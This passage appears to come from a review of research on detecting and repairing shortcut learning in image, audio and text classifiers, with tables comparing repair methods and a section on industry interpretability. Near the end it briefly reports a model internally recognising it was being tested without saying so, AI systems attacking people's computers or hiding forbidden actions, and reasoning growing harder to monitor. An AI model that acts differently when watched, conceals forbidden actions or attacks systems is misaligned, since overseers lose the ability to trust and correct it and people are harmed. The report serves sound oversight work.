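Bolaños and colleagues report no false alarms, but they counted only mentions of the second sound. For a classifier trained on applause without laughter, the method also reported "beep", "explosion" and "crowd noise". The researchers think "explosion" was a misheard burst of clapping. The other two probably came from real sounds in the recordings, since 21 of the 30 clips had crowd-related labels and 15 had music-related ones. The researchers present these two as unexpected shortcuts that the method discovered, but they didn't remove the crowd noise or the music to check whether the classifier used either one. An auditor without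 a list of the planted sounds would have had to investigate all three reports.

With text classifiers, researchers can search for shortcuts more thoroughly, even without inspecting the model's internals. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) has a language model propose suspicious patterns as small programs, such as one that checks whether a sentence contains "never". It keeps the patterns that correlate with a label in two separate parts of the data, edits each one out of real examples without changing the meaning, and measures how the classifier's answer shifts. On a task of judging whether one sentence contradicts or follows from another, the edits confirmed nine of ten patterns for the language model BERT but only six for a related model, RoBERTa, so searching the data alone would have overstated RoBERTa's faults. The confirmed patterns included two known biases, overlapping words and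 negation, so this too was mainly a test of whether a method could recover known cues.

### Grouping heatmaps when exceptions are rare

Spectral relevance analysis, which groups similar heatmaps, found the blue aeroplane borders, which nobody had suspected. Delzer and Bender tested how well it sorts images by a cue when very few images break the pattern. They used nine versions of five datasets, and in most versions the rarest groups made up 1% of the images. The method produced usable labels for five of the nine versions. The table shows the percentage of images in each identified group that belonged there.

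| Dataset version | Cue | Common groups | Rare groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, two rare groups | Brightness of background | 100, 100 | 100, 82 |
| Squares, one rare group | Brightness of background | 98 to 100 | 100 |
| Smiling faces, two rare groups | Opacity of a watermark | 99, 99 | 20, 58 |
| Tissue slides, one rare group | Colour cast from each hospital | 65 to 100 | 82 |
| Ovarian follicles | Size of follicle | 87, 97 | 76, 63 |

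In the worst result, 20%, only 6 of the 30 faces the method put in a group belonged there. The method gave no usable labels for either dataset in which networks had to recognise blond hair and gender was the shortcut. Gender shows in many features, including beards, make-up and the shape of the chin. The networks also relied on gender less than on the simpler cues, so their heatmaps may have contained less of a pattern to find.

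These figures probably overstate how well the method works. Automatic grouping almost never worked, so Delzer and Bender drew the groups by hand on plots of the heatmaps, after trying many settings. They also knew which cue they were looking for, and doubt that someone without that knowledge could get the same results. But they needed a label for every image to repair the models. An auditor who only wants to know whether a model relies on a watermark could learn that from a few clear examples.

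The search also turned up two cues that nobody had planned. Some tissue slides had a black bar, and by chance all of these slides fell into one class. In the blond-hair data, the heatmaps often grouped by background colour. Both count as unplanned finds by inspection, since the method looks inside the network. But the researchers had no labels for these cues and didn't test whether the networks relied on them. The black bar also stood out so much that it hid the colour cast they wanted to find.

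### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

Inspection can also produce false findings. In 2009 neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner, and a standard analysis reported brain regions that responded to the people's emotions. The analysis tested many regions without correcting for the number of tests. Someone who checks 200 parts of a network at the usual 5% threshold should likewise expect about ten hits by chance.

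*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* collects similar results from neural networks with random weights. These networks had learned nothing, yet researchers obtained plausible attribution maps, probes, sparse autoencoder features and even causal explanations from them. In their 2020 study, for example, Adebayo and colleagues replaced the weights in the upper layers of a trained image network with random numbers, and the attribution maps from several methods hardly changed, including those from one version of layer-wise relevance propagation.

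The remedy that *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes is to run the same analysis on B randomised copies of the network and calculate

p = (1 + number of copies that score at least as well as the real network) / (B + 1)

For example, if 4 of 100 random copies match the real network, p is 5/101, or about 0.05. Twenty copies are enough to get p below 0.05, but only if none of them matches the real network.

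In one experiment, probes predicted from BERT's activations whether film reviews were positive. Probes on every layer of the trained model did much better than guessing, but none did reliably better than probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. A random network still gives each word its own pattern of activations, so a probe can learn which words appear in positive reviews. In a second experiment, on parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did better than probes on the random copies. Similarly, a probe might detect a watermark in the activations of an image network that had never been trained.

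Comparing a model with a randomly weighted network is a weak test for work on shortcuts. The sound models in the tables above had learned their tasks properly, yet their maps still highlighted the tag. A network trained on data in which the cue is uninformative is a more useful comparison, but a developer can train one only after identifying the cue. The paper also exempts exploratory work meant to suggest hypotheses, and a search for unknown shortcuts is exploratory. The random-weights test belongs at the next stage, alongside the confirmation test.

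Confirmation tests inside a network can also miss a real shortcut. Some networks have several routes to the same answer, and when researchers switch off one, another can compensate. A feature may therefore be part of a shortcut even if removing it seems to change nothing. Editing the cue out of the input avoids this problem because it affects every route at once.

### Mapping several shortcuts in one dataset

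Averaging maps over a dataset can hide a cue that appears in only some images or whose position varies. Achara and colleagues therefore map shortcuts image by image, using three networks. The first is the model being audited. The second learns the same task from data in which a sensitive attribute, such as sex, is balanced. The third learns to predict the attribute itself.

For each image, the method divides the three attribution maps into a grid and ranks the squares by importance. It uses linear regression to remove whatever the balanced network's ranking can explain from the other two rankings, then correlates what is left:

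ρ = (1 / (R − 1)) Σᵢ z₁ᵢz₂ᵢ

R is the number of squares, and z₁ᵢ and z₂ᵢ are the standardised remainders for square i in the audited network and the attribute network. A high ρ suggests that the audited network gives more importance to areas where the attribute is visible than the task requires. Each product z₁ᵢz₂ᵢ shows how much square i contributes to ρ. A positive product can mean either that both networks gave the square unusually high importance or that both gave it unusually little.

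The method then groups images whose contributions have a similar layout. On five datasets, including faces, chest X-rays and skin lesions, it found several patterns within the same dataset. The groups had different error rates, so an auditor could start with the images most likely to produce errors. The method helps describe a shortcut but not discover one, because someone must name the attribute and have labels for it before the analysis begins.

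### What makes a shortcut findable

Inspection can reveal a cue only if the cue appears in the examples somebody inspects. If a proportion q of a class carries the cue, the chance that n randomly chosen images include at least one with it is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. About a fifth of the PASCAL horse photographs carried the copyright tag, so ten photographs would include a tagged one 89% of the time. If only 1% had carried it, ten photographs would include one less than 10% of the time, and a person would need to inspect about 300 for a 95% chance of seeing one. Grouping heatmaps makes it practical to cover that many, but the method works poorly when a group is very small.

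People reading attribution maps find a cue much more easily if it is visible and stays in one place, as tags and stripes do. Blur is hard to find even for someone who knows about it. Location matters less when software groups the heatmaps, since the best results in the reproducibility study came when the cue was the brightness of the whole background. It helped that this cue was simple and looked the same in every image, neither of which was true of gender.

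Finally, somebody has to recognise that the pattern is wrong for the task. A doctor could see that asthma shouldn't lower the risk of dying from pneumonia, and a plant biologist could rule out the gel under a leaf as a relevant cue. The evidence that expertise helps comes from individual cases like these, not from a measured comparison of experts and novices. The 200-person study is consistent with this, since only participants who had been told what might be wrong with the faulty model turned against it. If an inspection finds nothing, the developer therefore has some reassurance that the model doesn't rely on common, conspicuous cues such as tags, but very little about blur, contrast or gender.

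## How much the repairs gain, and whether a developer profits

Finding a shortcut is useful to a developer only if a repair makes the model better in actual use. The repairs described so far are hard to compare because each team used different data and a different model, but Delzer and Bender tried five repairs on the same faulty image classifiers. They used the nine dataset versions on which they had tested heatmap grouping. Three of the five repairs came from research on explaining models.

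### Nine faulty classifiers

The researchers trained one small network, a ResNet-18, on each version. In eight of the nine, they had made a cue agree closely with the label in at least one class. For example, when the task was to spot breast cancer in tissue slides, the cue was a hospital's colour cast. Each of these eight versions had 800 training images and 200 validation images for choosing between settings. Four had two rare groups, as in the waterbird example, and four had one. Each rare group had eight training images and two validation images.

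The ninth version consisted of microscope images of ovarian follicles and kept their natural bias. Growing follicles tend to be larger than immature ones, but size isn't a valid way to tell them apart. The smallest group had 93 training images.

Ordinary accuracy overstated how well some of these classifiers worked. The one trained on tissue slides, where two of the four groups were rare, classified 99% of its validation images correctly, but only 55.3% of the images in a test set with equally sized groups.

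### Two repairs that don't use explanations

Ordinary training minimises the average error over all images, so a group of eight among 800 counts for very little. *Group distributionally robust optimisation* minimises the error of whichever group is doing worst:

minimise, over θ, the largest L_g(θ)

Here θ is the network's weights and L_g is the average error on group g. In practice, training gives each group an importance and raises it when that group's error is high, so all groups still contribute.

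The method also adds C/√n_g to each group's error, where n_g is the number of images in the group and C is a constant. With C = 1, this adds 0.05 for a group of 392 images and 0.35 for a group of 8, so training focuses more on the rare group even when the errors are equal. The network could satisfy this objective by memorising the eight images. To discourage that, the method pushes the network's weights strongly towards zero.

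*Deep feature reweighting* assumes that the network can already detect the right evidence but that its last layer gives the cue too much weight. It therefore retrains only the last layer, using a set with equal numbers of images from every group. In eight of the nine versions, that set had 32 images, eight from each group.

Neither repair requires looking inside the network, but both require somebody to know the cue and label images by it.

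### Two repairs that use a concept direction

Two other repairs belong to the Class Artifact Compensation family. The projective form, which gives every image the cue reading of an average clean image, is the one that Anders and colleagues had tried on ImageNet. Delzer and Bender also retrained the later layers afterwards. They usually got the best results by calculating the concept direction as

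v = cov(a, q) / var(q)

where a is an image's activations and q is 1 if the image has the cue and 0 if it doesn't. For a yes-or-no cue, this equals the average activation with the cue minus the average without it. When one of those averages comes from only eight images, the direction can easily pick up something else they have in common.

The newer *Right Reason* form leaves the activations alone and adds a penalty to the training objective. Leaving out an optional weighting of the classes, the objective is

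L = prediction error + λ(∇f(a) · v)²

The gradient ∇f(a) measures how the output responds to each activation, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If the cue's direction is (0.6, 0.8) and the gradient is (2, 1), their dot product is 2, so the penalty is 4λ. If training changes the gradient to (2, −1.5), the dot product is zero. The output still depends on both activations, but a small move along the cue's direction no longer changes it.

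Unlike the penalties other researchers used on sugar-beet and skin-lesion networks, this one doesn't need a mask marking the irrelevant pixels, so it can also target a cue with no particular location, such as a colour cast.

### Counterfactual knowledge distillation

The fifth repair, *counterfactual knowledge distillation*, adds new training images. It has four steps:

1. Edit an image just enough to change the network's answer, using a generative model to keep the result realistic.
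2. Ask a teacher, normally a human expert, which class the edited image belongs to.
3. If the teacher says the class hasn't changed, add the edited image to the training data with its original label. Otherwise discard it.
4. Retrain the network on the enlarged dataset.

For example, a network might use a bold watermark as a sign that a person is smiling. Given an unsmiling face with a faint watermark, the editing tool may darken the watermark, and the network then classifies the face as smiling. The teacher disagrees, so the dataset gains an unsmiling face with a bold watermark, the kind of image it lacked. The teacher has to recognise a smile but doesn't need to know about the watermark.

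The method can also work when the data contains no images in which the cue and the label don't match, as in the early COVID-19 datasets. The other four repairs need such images.

Delzer and Bender count this as an explanation-based repair, but it depends very little on the network's internals. The editing tool trains a smoother copy of the network and follows the copy's gradients. A copy can learn from the original's outputs alone, so in principle somebody could find the cue this way without seeing the original's weights or activations.

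### What the five repairs gained

The table gives average-group accuracy on the test images, in per cent. The last two rows are means calculated from the published results. The first four repairs used correct cue labels for every image.

| Dataset version | No repair | Reweighting | Robust optimisation | Projection | Right Reason penalty | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, two rare groups | 51.1 | 52.1 | 61.3 | 78.6 | 79.6 | 94.5 |
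| Squares, one rare group | 68.1 | 73.9 | 77.1 | 85.2 | 92.4 | 91.5 |
| Smiling, two rare groups | 51.3 | 57.5 | 56.3 | 65.9 | 68.7 | 79.6 |
| Smiling, one rare group | 59.4 | 58.2 | 64.0 | 65.6 | 80.5 | 86.6 |
| Blond hair, two rare groups | 72.7 | 73.1 | 73.0 | 74.4 | 74.5 | 79.1 |
| Blond hair, one rare group | 76.2 | 76.9 | 77.2 | 77.1 | 78.6 | 87.2 |
| Tissue slides, two rare groups | 55.3 | 63.2 | 72.6 | 72.1 | 81.3 | 78.7 |
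| Tissue slides, one rare group | 75.4 | 81.8 | 81.0 | 81.5 | 75.1 | 75.4 |
| Ovarian follicles | 72.5 | 82.7 | 79.2 | 76.6 | 79.8 | 83.9 |
| **Mean** | 64.7 | 68.8 | 71.3 | 75.2 | 78.9 | 84.1 |
| **Mean worst-group accuracy** | 22.3 | 35.8 | 48.4 | 47.9 | 60.5 | 63.4 |

Average-group accuracy rose by about 4 points with reweighting, 7 with robust optimisation, 11 with projection, 14 with the Right Reason penalty and 19 with distillation. Distillation scored highest on six of the nine versions and was the only repair that helped much when the cue was gender, the most complex of the five cues.

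The methods rank less clearly for the worst group, where robust optimisation did as well as projection and the Right Reason penalty came within 3 points of distillation.

The advantage of the explanation-based repairs also comes mostly from the squares and the faces. On those six versions, distillation gained an average of 23 points and robust optimisation gained 5. On the three medical versions, distillation gained 12 and robust optimisation gained 10, so a hospital would have much less reason to choose the more elaborate method than the overall averages suggest.

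On tissue slides with one rare group, the simplest repair, reweighting, worked best. It raised average-group accuracy from 75.4% to 81.8%, while distillation left it unchanged and lowered worst-group accuracy from 42.1% to 36.2%. The researchers looked through the edited slides to find out why. Some edits had changed the cells and others mainly the colour, but without training in pathology they couldn't tell what was wrong.

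### Reasons to discount the ranking

The gains are large partly because the faults were severe. The researchers planted or strengthened the correlation in every version except the follicles, and kept examples that broke it extremely scarce. On the follicles, reweighting came within 1.2 points of distillation, but that test set has only about 150 images, so a few changed predictions could reverse the ranking.

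Reweighting was also at a disadvantage. Its developers recommend retraining the last layer on images the network hasn't seen. Delzer and Bender used images from the original training set, because giving reweighting extra data would have been unfair to the other methods. In most versions, the network already classified all or nearly all of the 32 images correctly, so there was almost no error left to learn from. On the follicles, where the network started at 81.6% accuracy, reweighting worked well.

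For distillation, however, the researchers replaced the human expert with an unusually good teacher, an *oracle*, which was a second network trained on a version of the data with equal groups. A developer who had that data could use the oracle as the product. A person could easily be the teacher for smiles or hair colour, but the tissue slides would need a pathologist, who might disagree with the oracle about artificially edited cells.

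Bender also led the work that introduced distillation and the editing tool it uses here. The comparison doesn't seem biased toward distillation, since the two compensation methods were tuned extensively while distillation ran mostly on its default settings. But a team with no stake in distillation should repeat the test.

Chance also affected the results a lot. With only two validation images from each rare group, the researchers often couldn't tell which settings were best. On the follicles, projection scored 76.6% with the settings that had looked best on the validation images, but it would have scored 81.1% with another way of calculating the concept direction. That difference is larger than the average gain from reweighting. The study also used only one network design and one faulty network per version, and its authors regard the results as a guide to trends, not a definitive ranking.

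### Repairs with labels from heatmaps

Developers rarely have correct cue labels for every image, so Delzer and Bender repeated the four label-based repairs with labels obtained by grouping heatmaps. They did this on the five versions where grouping gave usable labels. The table gives the mean gain in average-group accuracy on those versions, in percentage points.

| Repair | Correct labels | Labels from heatmaps |
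|---|---|---|
| Reweighting | 5.9 | 2.0 |
| Robust optimisation | 7.3 | 6.5 |
| Projection | 13.9 | 10.7 |
| Right Reason penalty | 15.4 | 12.1 |

Reweighting loses about two thirds of its gain, while the other three repairs keep most of theirs. These figures are averages, and some individual repairs failed. On the follicles, the network repaired with the Right Reason penalty scored 68.8%, below the unrepaired network's 72.5%. On the smiling faces with two rare groups, the penalty's score dropped from 68.7% with correct labels to 57.0% with mislabelled validation images. The search had produced another version of that network that did nearly as well as the best one with correct labels, but the researchers picked a worse version because of the mislabelling.

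Distillation uses no cue labels, so it avoids this problem. Its mean gain on the same five versions was 21.3 points.

### Larger datasets

The simpler repairs do better when exceptions to the pattern are less rare. According to Delzer and Bender, earlier studies got good results from reweighting and robust optimisation when the rare groups had several hundred training images. In its original test, reweighting matched robust optimisation using a balanced set a quarter the size of the training data.

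They also cite several large benchmark studies with mixed results. In some, ordinary training matched or beat the leading repairs. As far as they know, none of those benchmarks includes distillation or the Right Reason penalty. The benchmarks therefore don't contradict the table, but they suggest its gaps would shrink on a larger, less extreme dataset.

Judging by the table, data also seems to matter more than the choice of algorithm. Reweighting and distillation both retrained only the network's last layer, but reweighting gained 4 points and distillation gained 19. The main difference was that distillation trained on new images of the rare kind.

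Lee and colleagues describe a shortcut in *natural language inference*, the task of judging whether one sentence implies or contradicts another. Models trained on popular datasets could often answer correctly after reading only one of the two sentences. Researchers found this shortcut by changing the inputs, then reduced it by choosing harder examples, filtering out the ones that gave away the answer, generating altered copies or training against an adversary. Lee and colleagues argue that inspecting a model's internals could find such faults with less trial and error, but only if the methods become more reliable.

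### When a repair pays

Average-group accuracy counts rare groups as heavily as common ones, but a product's users may hardly ever meet the exceptions. Suppose a repair lowers accuracy by a loss l on cases where the cue still works and raises it by a gain g on cases where it doesn't. If a share s of all cases is of the second kind, overall accuracy changes by

s × g − (1 − s) × l

The repair therefore produces a net gain when s is greater than l/(l + g). The table applies this threshold to three repairs from earlier cases, with losses and gains in percentage points.

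| Repaired classifier | Loss where the cue works | Gain where it doesn't | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professors and nurses, 55 features removed, then retrained | 4.2 | 66.6 | 6% |
| Newsgroup posts, misleading words removed | 5.4 | 11.7 | 32% |
| Sugar-beet leaves, background penalty | 4 | 6 | 40% |

The repair would benefit the biography classifier even if as few as one biography in 17 broke the pattern. It would benefit the leaf classifier only if at least two in five images came from somewhere without the telltale agar. Images taken in a field would certainly meet that threshold, but images from the laboratory that took the original pictures never would.

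Every mistake counts equally in these figures. If the exceptions include cancers that a doctor would otherwise have caught, a repair could be worthwhile at a much lower share.

A developer may also lose sales before this benefit appears. The leaf network's repair lowered its score on the original kind of image, so a buyer comparing advertised scores would prefer the faulty version. The developer has more reason to make the repair if buyers test products on their own data, or if it is held responsible for failures after the sale. For example, an Indiana hospital that ran its own test would have found the pneumonia network trained on two hospitals' pooled images much less attractive.

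### Labour and computing

The five repairs make very different demands on people and computers.

| Repair | What people must supply | Computing in the study |
|---|---|---|
| Reweighting | Cue labels for a balanced set | Usually a few passes through a small set |
| Robust optimisation | Cue labels for all training and validation images | Often several hundred passes, at most two hours |
| Projection | Cue labels for a representative sample | At most 25 passes, typically one to two minutes |
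| Right Reason penalty | Cue labels for a representative sample | Sometimes over 200 passes, each 10% to 100% slower than usual |
| Distillation | A verdict on every edited image | The most of the five, including training an image generator |

The times for projection and the Right Reason penalty cover a single choice of settings, but both methods needed a wide search over settings. The best layer for projection differed even between two versions of the same dataset, so a developer can't reuse the settings from an earlier repair.

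For distillation, the researchers made four edited copies of each image, or about 4,000 copies for a typical version with 1,000 images. A human teacher would need 11 hours to judge them at ten seconds each. Labelling the original images by a known cue would take less than three hours at the same speed. Distillation therefore makes most sense when nobody knows the cue or when exceptions are too rare for labels to help much.

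The experiments needed little computing because the networks and datasets were small. The study doesn't show how much computing distillation would need for a large commercial model or a task with many classes. The editing tool handles one change of class at a time, so a task with many classes could quickly require an impractical number of edited images.

A developer could instead spend the same money on better data. In the earlier cases of chest X-ray and ImageNet classifiers, better data helped far more than repairing the model, although neither comparison was controlled. New medical data can be very expensive, but varied data can also weaken cues that nobody has noticed, whereas all the repairs except distillation require someone to identify the cue first.

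External tests can show that a model fails at a new hospital, which is often all a buyer needs to know. The developer still has to find out why it fails, and attribution maps helped with that in the COVID-19 study.

### Inspection of released products

Some evidence from 2026 suggests that inspection helps developers with products they release. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used natural language autoencoders in the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. Besides the language switching, the tool revealed cases where the model's activations indicated that it recognised it was being tested, although it didn't say so. This would not have appeared in an ordinary transcript, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently in normal use. However, Anthropic has published no figures on the language switching from before and after a repair.

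Anthropic's interpretability team has since moved further towards practical uses, according to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). The team used to aim mainly at fully understanding how neural networks work, but now concentrates more on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Anthropic already runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, though the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

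One reason Lindsey gives is that models' written reasoning may become less useful for spotting problems. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Another reason is the need to investigate incidents, including cases where AI systems attacked real people's computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions.

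Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar change a year earlier. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Smith describes a move from ambitious reverse-engineering of networks to solving specific problems and measuring progress by experiment.

These decisions show that two leading developers consider inspection worth paying for. They are weaker evidence that it is profitable, because both teams justify the work by its value for safety. Preventing a serious incident could save a company a lot of money, but that saving is hard to measure because the incident never happened.

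Anthropic also uses inspection as a selling point, telling businesses in its *Interpretability info sheet* that the techniques "promise an audit trail" for a model's outputs, which could matter in regulated industries such as finance. An audit trail could be worth money even if it never made a model more accurate. But this is marketing for a future benefit, and many of the detailed claims in the autoencoders' descriptions sound plausible but are wrong, which would make those descriptions a poor audit trail.

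Lee and colleagues mention a more direct gain in *Sieve*, a set of sparse autoencoders for computer code. Adjusting features related to regular expressions (patterns for searching text) improved a language model's results on tasks that involved them. However, this steered the model towards a particular kind of output rather than repairing a shortcut. They warn that adjusting a feature can work on one input and fail or have side effects on another.

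### Reading a finished model or training a readable one

All five repairs in the comparison, and the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, started from networks that nobody had designed to be interpretable. Their benefits are a reason to invest in inspection tools and to keep access to a model's weights, but not to accept a less accurate model because it is easier to interpret.

The evidence for training a model to be readable is much narrower. On the pneumonia records, making the model readable did not reduce accuracy and made the asthma term easy to correct. For images, the adversarially robust network helped find faults in ImageNet but was far less accurate than the best classifiers.

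Lee and colleagues also discuss *concept bottleneck models*, which first predict a list of concepts chosen by experts and then base their answer on those predictions. Experts can correct mistakes in this list, which an ordinary network doesn't have. On X-rays of arthritic knees, such corrections made a concept bottleneck model significantly more accurate.

That gain requires an expert to look at each new X-ray. The developer also needs concept labels to train the model, and a list of concepts made for one task seldom suits another. The fairest comparison would be with an ordinary network that gets the same expert help, since an expert who can correct the model's reading of arthritis signs in an X-ray could often correct the diagnosis too.
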